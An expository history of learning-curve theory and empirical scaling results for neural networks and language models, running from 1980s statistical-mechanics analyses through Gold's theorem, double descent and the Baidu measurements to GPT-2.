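In the 1980s, some physicists began to study the weights of a neural network as they study the atoms in a magnet, by counting their possible arrangements. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby concluded that the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of weights to lower a large network's error appreciably. They also found that if the weights and outputs vary smoothly, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. In networks that are not smooth, the error can also drop suddenly from high to zero.

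Haussler and colleagues turned this style of argument into rigorous theorems. One of their examples is a perceptron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. Each of its m weights is either +1 or −1, and the correct answers come from another perceptron of the same kind, called the teacher. Most candidate settings of the weights differ from the teacher's in about half the weights and are wrong about half the time, so examples eliminate them quickly. The few candidates that closely resemble the teacher take more examples to eliminate.

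Suppose about e^(m·s(ε)) candidates have an error of ε, where s(ε) measures how numerous they are, and training uses α examples per weight. The expected number of survivors with that error is

e^(m[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

In a large network, this is enormous when the bracket is positive and nearly zero when it is negative. Above α = 1.448, the bracket is negative for every error above zero, so only the teacher remains. For 10,000 weights, perfect learning takes at most about 14,500 examples, while the VC bound suggests roughly a million. Less rigorous calculations by physicists put the jump to perfect learning even earlier, at 1.245 examples per weight.

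The jump depends on the learner being able to match the problem almost perfectly. When Haussler and colleagues restricted the candidates so that none had an error below about 1.2%, the jump disappeared from their bound and the curve became gradual. Text is partly unpredictable and no network matches it exactly, so these results would suggest a smooth curve for a language model's average loss.

Haussler and colleagues also found power laws with exponents other than 1/2 and 1. For a perceptron with noisy inputs, they derived four bounds on the same learning curve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponents were 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 2, depending on how much information about the problem the calculation used. An exponent from a general bound may therefore reflect the information the theorist left out more than how fast the machine learns.

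These exponents are all larger than those of language models. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, explains that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically give exponents of 1/2 or 1, depending on how one measures the loss. He conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unlimited complexity, so that there is always more to learn. Hilberg's hypothesis is that language has a similar property.

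Learners with infinitely many parameters could have smaller exponents. One example is a Gaussian process, which predicts by combining an infinite series of fixed features, each weaker than the one before. If the strength of the i-th feature falls as i^(−r), an approximation by Peter Sollich and Anason Halees, which Viering and Loog review, gives a learning-curve exponent of (r − 1)/r. This is 1/2 for r = 2 and about 0.09 for r = 1.1. The theory therefore allowed for a curve as slow as a language model's, but someone would have had to find the value of r for text to predict it.

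### The Bell Labs forecast

In the early 1990s a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories, which Vapnik had joined, wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training. The usual shortcut was to train the competing designs on a small part of the data and keep the best. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (*Learning Curves*, 1993) pointed out that this can pick the wrong design, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best design with 10,000 examples is no longer the best with more than 15,000.

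They proposed extrapolating each curve instead, using the formulas

test error = a + b/t^α, and training error = a − b/t^α.

Here a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets the height of the curve, and α is the exponent. The floor a is hard to estimate from test errors alone, because a curve that is still falling may level off at any lower value. But the training and test errors sum to 2a for every t, and their difference is 2b/t^α. On logarithmic axes, the sum and the difference are straight lines that give a, b and α.

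The group tried this on three kinds of classifier:

- A linear classifier with 256 inputs had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The group fitted the lines to training sets of up to 2,560 examples and extended the curves to about 15,000. They called the prediction excellent.
- A fully connected network had 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its sum and difference also followed straight lines, which showed that the method was not limited to linear classifiers.
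- The practical test compared LeNet, a well-known network for reading digits, with a version that had additional feature detectors. The full database held 60,000 digits.

The group had results for the enlarged LeNet from only three sizes of training set. By extrapolating the curve, they predicted that its error on the full database would be less than half that of the old network, so they went ahead with the long training run. They showed the forecast and the result on a graph and reported good agreement, but did not give a number for the remaining difference.

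Cortes and colleagues justified their formula with the work of Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, and cited calculations for simple classifiers that gave exponents between 1/2 and 1. Their own fits fell within this range, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9. They also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory of the time explained. The very small exponents of language models fit this pattern, since predicting text is much harder than reading digits, but three digit-recognition tasks are a weak basis for extrapolation.

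The Bell Labs paper can reasonably be called an early example of how developers use scaling laws today. They fit a curve to cheap training runs and use it to decide whether to pay for an expensive one. Some admirers now call the paper the first scaling law, but Amari and Murata had derived a power law with a floor by 1991, for the same loss that language models use, and Viering and Loog trace the theoretical study of learning curves to at least 1965.

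The paper's forecast was also much narrower than a modern scaling law, because it covered only the amount of data and had no formula for network size or compute budget. The decisive extrapolation went from 12,000 examples to 60,000, a factor of five, whereas some of the trends of 2020 spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. It was also unsafe to assume that every learner followed a power law. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 data sets, in which a simple formula fitted the learning curve well for 86. An exponential fitted best for 64 of those 86, and a power law for 13.

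### Network size and the curse of dimensionality

All these curves hold the network fixed and vary the data. The effect of size belongs to approximation theory, which asks how closely a formula with m parameters can match a given function. Hutter explains the basic result with a grid. Take a function of d input numbers, each between 0 and 1, whose slope is limited. Divide the space of inputs into small cubes of side ε and store one value for each. This takes m = (1/ε)^d parameters and leaves an error proportional to ε, which is m^(−1/d). If the function is smoother, with k bounded derivatives, better methods bring the error down to

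m^(−k/d).

In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that no reasonable method can improve on this rate for all such functions, and in 1996 Hrushikesh Mhaskar showed that neural networks can achieve it. This is a power law in the number of parameters, derived long before anyone measured one in a language model. But halving the error takes 2^(d/k) times as many parameters, which soon becomes absurd:

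| Input numbers, d | Parameters needed to halve the error, k = 1 | The same, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1.4 times as many |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ times | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ times | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ times |

Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. A context of a thousand tokens takes at least a thousand numbers to describe, and with that many dimensions the formula's requirements far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Extra smoothness would help, but text is not obviously smooth, since inserting the word "not" can reverse what a reader expects next. Anyone who applied the formula to language in 1996 would have concluded that making networks bigger was pointless.

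But the formula describes the hardest function with k derivatives, just as the VC bound describes the worst data, and the function that predicts text may be far easier to learn. Real contexts also fill only a tiny part of the space of possible contexts. After 2020, researchers revived the formula by replacing d with the much smaller number of directions in which real data vary.

Amari's law and the approximation rate are also relevant to the fourth claim, about how to divide a compute budget. A larger network can approximate the truth more closely, so the approximation error falls as m^(−q), with q = k/d. But it also has more parameters to estimate, which adds m/2t to the loss. If compute C is 6mt, the sum of these two terms is lowest when m grows as C^(1/(2+q)) and t as C^((1+q)/(2+q)). When q is very small, both exponents are close to 1/2, so the network and the data should grow at almost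 the same rate, which is nearly what the 2022 fit recommended.

None of the papers of the period made this calculation, and it uses Amari's law far outside the range where it holds. Still, the division of compute between network size and data hardly depends on q. Even at q = 0.5, the network should grow as C^0.4. A theorist who was badly wrong about how fast loss falls could therefore still have given roughly the right advice about that division.

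## Theoretical reasons to expect failure, 1967 to 2019

Several theoretical results, including the curse of dimensionality, seemed to count against training large networks on raw text. Mathematicians proved that no learner can reliably identify a language from example sentences alone, that training even a tiny network can be intractable, and that all learning methods are equally good on average. Statistics textbooks said that a model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly will do badly on new data. The theorems are still correct, but the practical advice people drew from them depended on further assumptions that turned out not to hold for language models.

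### Identifying a language from its sentences

In 1967 E. Mark Gold analysed a learner that sees the sentences of an unknown language one at a time. He treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a list of candidate languages and guesses one of them after each sentence. Every sentence of the true language eventually turns up, in any order and with repeats, but nobody tells the learner which strings are ungrammatical. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, which Gold called identification in the limit.

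*Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) gives the best-known result, that no learner can succeed on all the candidate languages if they include every finite language and at least one infinite one. A simple family of languages shows why. Let L₁ contain only the string "a", L₂ contain "a" and "aa", and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of a's. A learner that guesses L∞ when the correct language is L₅ cannot discover its mistake, because every string in L₅ also belongs to L∞. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits the strings it has seen will never reach L∞.

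Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* why a compromise between the two also fails. An opponent can show the learner sentences from L₁ until it settles on L₁, then add "aa" until it settles on L₂, and so on. If the learner always catches up, it sees every sentence of L∞ but keeps changing its guess and never settles on L∞. If at some point it doesn't catch up, the opponent keeps showing it sentences from the current language, which it never identifies.

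The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from the way children learn. According to his "poverty of the stimulus" argument, as Chater and Vitányi summarize it in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, children master an extremely complex grammar from noisy and partial input, with little or no correction, so they must be born with some knowledge of what human languages are like. Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as mathematical support for this argument. Applied to machines, the argument suggests that a network with no built-in grammar could not learn English from text, however much text it was trained on.

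But a language model only has to assign good probabilities, not name the correct grammar, and its probabilities can keep improving without ever being exactly right. Its training text also isn't chosen by an opponent. Suppose a learner has to decide whether a language contains all strings or only those of even length. If all strings were allowed and half of the sentences had odd lengths, the probability that twenty randomly drawn sentences would all have even lengths would be about one in a million. Seeing twenty such sentences is therefore very strong evidence for the even-length language when sentences are drawn at random, but it is no evidence in Gold's setting, where the opponent may be holding back the odd-length sentences. James Horning used probabilities in this way to learn grammars in 1969, two years after Gold's paper, and Scholz notes that such work falls entirely outside Gold's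 framework.

In 2007 Chater and Vitányi applied Solomonoff's theorem to language. They proved that an ideal learner, which looks for the shortest program that reproduces what it has heard, can learn to predict language, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and to produce language that is very probably indistinguishable from its input. Language models now do these things very well, and the proof came more than a decade before GPT-3. But it has the same limits as Solomonoff's theorem, so it was not a forecast about neural networks.

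In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's setting but changed the task. Their learner must eventually output only new strings that belong to the true language. They proved that this is possible, even against an opponent, for any list of infinite languages, including an infinite list. In the example of even-length strings, a learner that outputs only new strings of even length is right whichever language is true. But it will never produce an odd-length string, even if they make up half the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth. Their theorem helps explain why generating language is easier than Gold's result suggested, but it came after language models had been writing fluent English for years.

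Johnson cites an estimate that a child has acquired a language after about 4.3 million sentences. At ten tokens per sentence, GPT-3 was trained on about 7,000 times as many tokens (300 billion). Its success therefore does not show that a child could learn a language without innate knowledge, but it does count against the stronger claim that no amount of raw text would be enough.

### Training a network with three nodes

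The universal approximation theorems of 1989 did not show how to find a network's weights. Stephen Judd had already proved in 1987 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network can fit a given set of examples. Like the travelling salesman problem, this task has no known method that is fast on every large case. It remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

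Judd's networks were large and irregular. Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that training is NP-complete even for a simple network with d binary inputs, two hidden units and an output unit. Each unit is a perceptron with an adjustable threshold.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into training examples. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of people can be split into two teams so that no group on a given list is entirely in one team. With three people and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, it can be solved by putting persons 1 and 3 in one team and person 2 in the other. Blum and Rivest turn each person into a negative example (100, 010 and 001) and each group into a positive one (110 and 011), and add 000 as a positive example. Each hidden unit corresponds to a team and has to separate that team's members from all the positive examples. If one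 unit separated both 100 and 010 from 000, it would also separate 110 from 000, because the unit adds up its weighted inputs. But 110 is positive, so persons 1 and 2 cannot be in the same team. Six further examples rule out other ways of fitting the data. A fast training method that always worked would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Blum and Rivest saw their result as support for the view that training neural networks is intrinsically difficult, and they expected methods such as backpropagation to run slowly. They also noted that a different network might make the same data easy to learn. For a close variant of their network, they proved that a single unit can fit the same data if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the weights quickly. With 100 inputs, the single unit is easier to train even though it has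 about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 in the original network.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took this further by proving that a network with 2t + d weights can match any labels on t examples with d inputs each. Their proof also gives a way to find the weights, by reducing each example to a single number, putting the numbers in order, and solving for the weights one at a time. The question that Blum and Rivest proved hard is trivial for a network this large, because suitable weights always exist. This method gives no reason to expect good results on new examples, but it shows that the hardness came from requiring a small network.

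Abrahamsen and colleagues later strengthened the theorem in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*. They proved that finding weights with an error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. Developers of language models avoid this difficulty because they only need weights that give a lower loss on text, not the best possible weights or a method that works on every data set.

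### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the best-known of the "no free lunch" theorems for learning. He showed that all learning methods make equally many mistakes on cases outside their training data, averaged over all possible tasks. For example, a rule might assign yes or no to each of the eight combinations of three binary inputs. If the training data give the answers for six combinations, there are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, any prediction for a remaining combination is right half the time, so a learner that looks for simple patterns does no better than one that guesses.

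The theorem averages over every possible rule as if all were equally likely, and nearly all possible rules are patternless lists of answers. Text does have patterns, which is why programs such as gzip can compress it. The theorem's assumption therefore doesn't fit text, although people often cite the theorem as a reason why no general-purpose learner can succeed and why developers should build in expert knowledge of each subject, such as grammar for language.

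The theorem shows that a learner can succeed only if its assumptions suit the data. These assumptions can be very general, such as Solomonoff's preference for short programs. No theory can therefore derive a language model's learning curve without using any facts about text.

### More parameters than examples

The most direct warning about size came from statistics. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in its data, and one with too many also fits noise, so as a developer adds parameters, the error on new cases should fall and then rise in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes the statement in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard 2001 textbook, that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". The VC bounds gave no reason to expect otherwise, because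 they are uninformative for a network that can fit any labels on its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this view with an experiment on image recognition. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the images without changing anything else, and did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes. The table gives their results for networks of the Inception family, trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

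| Data and labels | Right on training images | Right on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, real labels | 100% | 86% |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100% | 10% |
| ImageNet, real labels | 99.5% | 60% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95% | 0.1% |

The CIFAR10 network had about 1.6 million parameters, or about 33 per training image, and could memorize random labels for all 50,000 images. When trained on the real labels, the same network classified 86% of new images correctly. A bound based only on the network's capacity has the same value in both cases. It must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, because that was the gap with random labels. Such a bound is also true for the real labels, but it cannot explain why the gap there was only 14 points.

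The networks in the table had no penalties on large weights or similar measures that might have kept them effectively simple. Adding such measures raised the accuracy on new ImageNet images from 60% to 78%, but this doesn't explain how the network reached 60% without them, when guessing would give 0.1%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks generalize well even though the set of functions they can learn is not simple.

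### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the textbook U-shaped curve was correct but incomplete. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As the models grew, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as the textbook curve predicted. It peaked at 10,000 parameters, where the model could only just fit every training example and was useless for classifying new images. With more parameters, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They called this pattern "double descent" and also found it in small neural networks and collections of decision trees.

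Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived an exact formula for a simple case. Suppose a quantity depends on 100 independent inputs, together with a little noise, and we have only 40 examples. We pick some of the inputs at random and fit a straight-line formula to them by least squares. If several formulas fit the examples perfectly, we take the one with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. With a total signal of 1 and noise of 0.04, the average squared error on new examples is:

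| Inputs used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

With 40 inputs and 40 examples, exactly one set of weights fits the data perfectly. Those weights must also fit the noise and the effects of the 60 missing inputs, so they are often very large and give extreme predictions for new cases. With 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the set with the smallest weights gives much less extreme predictions. Using all 100 inputs gives a lower error than using any smaller number, though the error is still far above the noise level of 0.04 because 40 examples reveal only 40% of the signal on average.

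The textbook advice is still right in some cases. If an analyst knows which inputs matter most and adds those first, the best model has fewer parameters than there are examples. The peak disappears if the analyst penalizes large weights by the right amount, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) showed in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Trevor Hastie also co-wrote the 2001 textbook.

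Without such a penalty, adding data can also increase the error. By the same formula, a model with 60 inputs has an error of 1.57 after training on 40 examples and 26.8 after 62. Whether loss falls with scale therefore depends on how developers train their models.

### Noise that does no harm

Researchers were still puzzled that a model could fit noisy labels perfectly and yet predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) showed exactly when this happens for linear models trained to fit the data with the smallest possible weights. The data must vary strongly in a few directions and very weakly in a huge number of others. Training can then fit the noise by spreading it over the weak directions, which hardly affect predictions for new cases.

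Suppose there are k strong directions and t examples. Up to a constant factor, fitting the noise adds an error of

σ²(k/t + t/R),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and R is the effective number of weak directions. If λᵢ is the variance of the data in the i-th weak direction, R equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is just the number of weak directions when they are all equally weak. Take 10 strong directions with a variance of 1 each, a million weak ones with a combined variance of 10, and 1,000 examples. The bracket is then 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.011, so fitting the noise perfectly does almost no damage. In this setting, a perfect fit is harmless only if the model has far more parameters than examples, which is nearly the opposite of the textbook warning.

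These conditions are hard to meet. If the data have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as the sample grows, the variances must shrink at almost exactly one rate for the harm to vanish. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) adds that if the true relationship is not linear, the smallest-weight solution generally does not approach the best possible linear prediction. Small weights cannot be the whole explanation in practice either. Zhang and colleagues used a related method to fit handwritten digits perfectly. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, even though the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390.

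Most of this theory came after the practice. Large neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, but Bartlett and colleagues trace the wider interest in perfect fits to a 2017 research programme in Berkeley, and the main proofs date from 2019. The peak was known much earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on it from as early as 1989. A theorist in the 1990s could have used that work to argue that larger models might be better. But neither the old results nor the new ones gave a power law for language, let alone its exponent.

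Double descent is also less relevant to language models than to image classifiers. Belkin and colleagues estimated that, to fit its training data perfectly, a network needs about as many parameters as the number of training examples times the number of classes. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens with a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it would have needed 1.5 × 10¹⁶ parameters, some 86,000 times as many as it had. It was also trained on most of its text only once. During a single pass, each passage is new to the model when its loss is measured, so the training loss and the test loss are almost the same. The warning about overfitting largely did not apply to language models because their developers had so much text.

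### Whether the warnings delayed anyone

None of the theorems ruled out success on natural data. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that no calculator can work out every truth of arithmetic. Calculators are still useful, because the truths they can't reach do not come up in ordinary use. Blum and Rivest likewise left open the possibility that a problem that is hard for one network could be easy for another. But the theorems also gave no reason to expect success, and some of the advice that failed came from theorists themselves.

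There is little direct evidence that these theoretical arguments caused delay. Johnson reports a psychologist's remark that Gold's theorem had a "chilling effect" on psychologists when they first heard of it, but this is one person's recollection and concerns research on children. Belkin and colleagues write that the U-shaped curve guided how people chose models in practice. They say double descent went unnoticed for so long partly because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs or used penalties that hide the peak. Neural network developers often stopped training as soon as the test error stopped improving, which also hides it.

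Developers also seem to have ignored the warnings. Five years after Blum and Rivest's paper, Vapnik's colleagues at Bell Labs were enlarging their digit-reading network. By 2017, a deep learning tutorial recommended choosing a network large enough to easily fit its training data perfectly.

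## Experiments with more data and larger models, 2001 to 2019

Engineers could test whether scale helps without a theorem, by giving a working program more text and measuring the result. Several groups did this from 2001, at first to improve their products. None of them derived a learning curve in advance, but by the end of 2019 they had gathered most of the evidence that the first published scaling laws for language models would build on.

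### A billion words for a grammar checker

Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker. Before developing more sophisticated algorithms, they decided to train an existing method on far more text. Their 2001 paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used a task in which a program must choose the word missing from a sentence, for example "then" or "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the training data.

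In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained four standard learning algorithms to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained the algorithms on larger and larger portions of this text and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words, and it was still rising at a billion.

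The choice of learner mattered less than the amount of text. Banko and Brill report in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* that the worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best one with 1 million. Their simplest learner only counted which words came directly before and after the hidden word. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The Bell Labs group had worried about such crossing curves in 1993. Banko and Brill also show that a researcher could easily have missed the effect of more text, because on a linear scale a curve that stopped at a million words seemed to be levelling off.

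Banko and Brill's results for two word pairs allow a rough comparison with theory. Between a million and a billion words, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". With an exponent of 1/2, a thousand times as much data would have divided the error by 32. It fell by factors of about 3 and 2, or exponents of roughly 0.16 and 0.09. Two points can't establish a power law, and they did not fit one, but the error clearly fell much more slowly than in the classical learning curves.

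They also examined a sample of the mistakes that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that was not in the training text, so more text might have fixed the mistake. In 42%, such as "It's like you're king of the hill", the learner's features were not enough to decide, and more text would not have helped. The quality of the labels also mattered. When the programs labelled extra text themselves, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million.

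### Two trillion words for translation

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens. These were n-gram models, which are tables of how often each short sequence of words occurs. A translation program uses such a table to choose the most natural English among candidate translations. The largest table held 300 billion sequences.

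At that size, the usual statistical methods for handling unseen sequences required a great deal of computation, so the group invented a crude substitute called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence of five words never occurred in the training text, the program looks up the last four and multiplies the result by 0.4. If those four never occurred either, it tries the last three, and so on, multiplying by 0.4 each time. The results are not proper probabilities, since they don't add up to 1, but with enough data they worked almost as well as the best standard method.

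According to *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini, 2012), translation quality in the Google experiments rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, from billions to trillions. In their own experiments, Turchi and colleagues also varied the number of translated sentence pairs, up to 18 million for French and English. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. For French and English, each doubling of the data added about 1.5 points on text from the same source as the training data, but only 0.6 on news articles. For Chinese and English, the gains were 2.1 and 0.6.

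Some attempts to improve results with more data failed. In *Deviations in language models on the web*, Osborne (2010) reported that he built a model from 144 billion tokens of web pages, after removing spam and duplicates, and found it next to impossible to improve translation with web data. He suspected that word frequencies on the web differed from those in edited text.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira urged their field to "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories" and to rely on data instead. The title adapts that of a 1960 essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics.

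These experiments support the claim that more data helps, but they can't show whether the improvement follows a power law. A straight-line trend, in which the score gains a fixed amount with every doubling of the data, can't continue forever because the score would pass 100%. A slow power law also looks almost straight when the amount of data is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because x^(−α) is close to 1 − α ln x when α ln x is small. With an exponent of 0.066, ten times as much data leaves 85.9% of the loss under the power law and 84.8% under the straight line. Noisy measurements over a narrow range would not distinguish the two.

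Scale alone was also not enough. Google's 2007 table of phrase counts had more entries than GPT-3 had parameters and was built from almost seven times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on, yet it could do little more than rank short phrases. Long contexts almost never recur, so the gains of the following decade required a model that could generalize between similar contexts, which a table of counts cannot do.

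### The Baidu measurements

In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how neural networks improve with more data. They wanted to predict how much data and computation a given improvement would require. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and the experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

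For each task, they took a leading network design and a large data set, shuffled the data, and divided it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, starting from 0.1% of the data or less. They removed measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, because these might have limited what the network could learn. For each subset, they searched for the network size and training settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of examples not used in training. The resulting curve shows the error of the best network for each amount of data, so the network grows along with the data.

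On logarithmic axes the curves had long straight stretches in all four fields. The last column of the table follows from the measured exponents.

| Task | What the error measures | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| German to English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
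| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong first choice | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | Right answer not in the top five | 0.488 | 4 times |

Hestness and colleagues compared these values with the learning-curve theory of the 1980s and 1990s, which mostly gave exponents of 1/2 or 1. They wrote that real applications usually fell between 0.07 and 0.35 and that no earlier theory explained this. The last row of the table lies outside their range and almost agrees with theory, so the mismatch depends partly on how one counts errors. Language had by far the lowest exponent. They saw this as an opportunity, because a method that raised it would bring immense gains.

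But the group found nothing that raised the exponent. For word prediction, they got almost parallel curves from two quite different designs, the LSTM, which passes a memory from word to word, and the recurrent highway network. Making the LSTM deeper, or changing the training algorithm for the character models, moved the curve up or down without changing its slope much. The group therefore suspected that the exponent depends more on the problem or the data than on the network.

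### How far the theory was wrong

Most of the older theoretical results describe a network of fixed size, whereas Baidu's networks grew with the amount of data, which makes the comparison with theory less direct. Hestness and colleagues tested the effect of this difference for translation. With the size fixed at 17 or 48 million parameters, the error followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When they chose the best network for each amount of data, the exponent dropped to 0.128. A good part of the gap between theory and experiment therefore comes from letting the network size vary. The rest may come from assumptions they could not test, such as whether any setting of the network's parameters could represent the true function.

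The floor is another difficulty. Theory gives an exponent for the excess loss, while the Baidu exponents for language describe the whole loss, including the entropy rate. If the loss is H + At^(−α), where H is the floor, the slope on logarithmic axes at any point is not α but

α × (excess loss / total loss).

If the excess over the floor made up a third of the loss, a measured slope of 0.066 would mean a true exponent of about 0.2. For the true exponent to be 0.5, the excess would have to be only 13% of the loss. This could be true at one point on the curve but not all along it, because the word models covered a 400-fold range of data. Over that range, an exponent of 0.5 would divide the excess by 20, and the curve would become almost flat. Hestness and colleagues saw a straight line. The theoretical exponents therefore fail for language even after allowing for a floor, though the mismatch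 is smaller than it appears from the raw numbers.

### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the network does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed there until they had about 25 examples of each of the thousand classes. In the power-law region, each new example still helps with unseen cases, but less and less. In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens because the remaining mistakes come from ambiguous data, wrong labels or other causes that more data cannot remove. They reached this region only on toy problems.

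Testing an idea with too little data can mislead an experimenter, because in the first region a good method and a useless one both look like guessing. A curve may also flatten early because the network is too small, and an experimenter who tried only that network might conclude that more data was useless. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours.

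The size of the best network grew more slowly than the amount of data. For the two-layer LSTM, it rose as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so ten times as much text called for a network about five times as large. This does not show how best to divide a compute budget, because the group looked for the best network for a given amount of data, not a given amount of computation. But they pointed out that a company could use the two curves together to estimate the hardware needed to reach a target accuracy.

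The Baidu group's method closely resembles the one Bell Labs used for handwritten digits in 1993. The group does not cite the Bell Labs paper and seems to have rediscovered the method independently.

### Size and data in one formula

In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and three colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They varied the size of the network and the amount of data separately, and described both effects with one formula:

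error ≈ a/n^α + b/m^β + c.

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. More data hardly helps if the network is too small, because the second term then dominates, and extra parameters hardly help if there is too little data. Rosenfeld and colleagues put this sum inside another function that keeps the error close to the level of guessing when n or m is tiny, which covers Hestness's small-data region.

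They tested the formula on six collections of images and three of text. They also fitted it to small networks trained on small portions of the data and predicted the error of larger ones. When they used networks up to a sixteenth of full size and up to an eighth of the data, the predictions were off by a few percent on average for the ImageNet photographs and by less than 1 percent for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

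Rosenfeld and colleagues extrapolated error quite successfully, but they did not derive their formula from theory. They listed how the error should behave at the extremes of model and data size, chose a simple formula that met those conditions, and fitted every constant to experiments. The formula's two exponents are the ones needed to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and the best-known fit of 2022 uses the same sum of three terms. However, their largest text dataset had only about 100 million words, while OpenAI was already training on billions.

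### GPT and GPT-2

OpenAI released its first GPT model, which had 117 million parameters, in June 2018. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a transformer, a network design that Google had introduced the year before, to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little further on each of twelve language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and it beat the best earlier results on nine of them.

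In February 2019, OpenAI researchers reported on GPT-2, for which they trained models of four sizes on the text of 8 million web pages. They tested these models without the task-specific training that the first GPT had received. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, which people can usually guess only if they have read the whole passage.

| Parameters | Correct last words |
|---|---|
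| 117 million | 46% |
| 345 million | 55% |
| 762 million | 60% |
| 1.5 billion | 63% |

Radford and colleagues wrote that performance across tasks improved log-linearly with model size. On this test the gain per doubling shrank from about 6 points to about 3, but every increase in size helped. They also found that even the largest model underfitted its training text, so a bigger one should do better. GPT-2 showed little ability on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles, for example, scored hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

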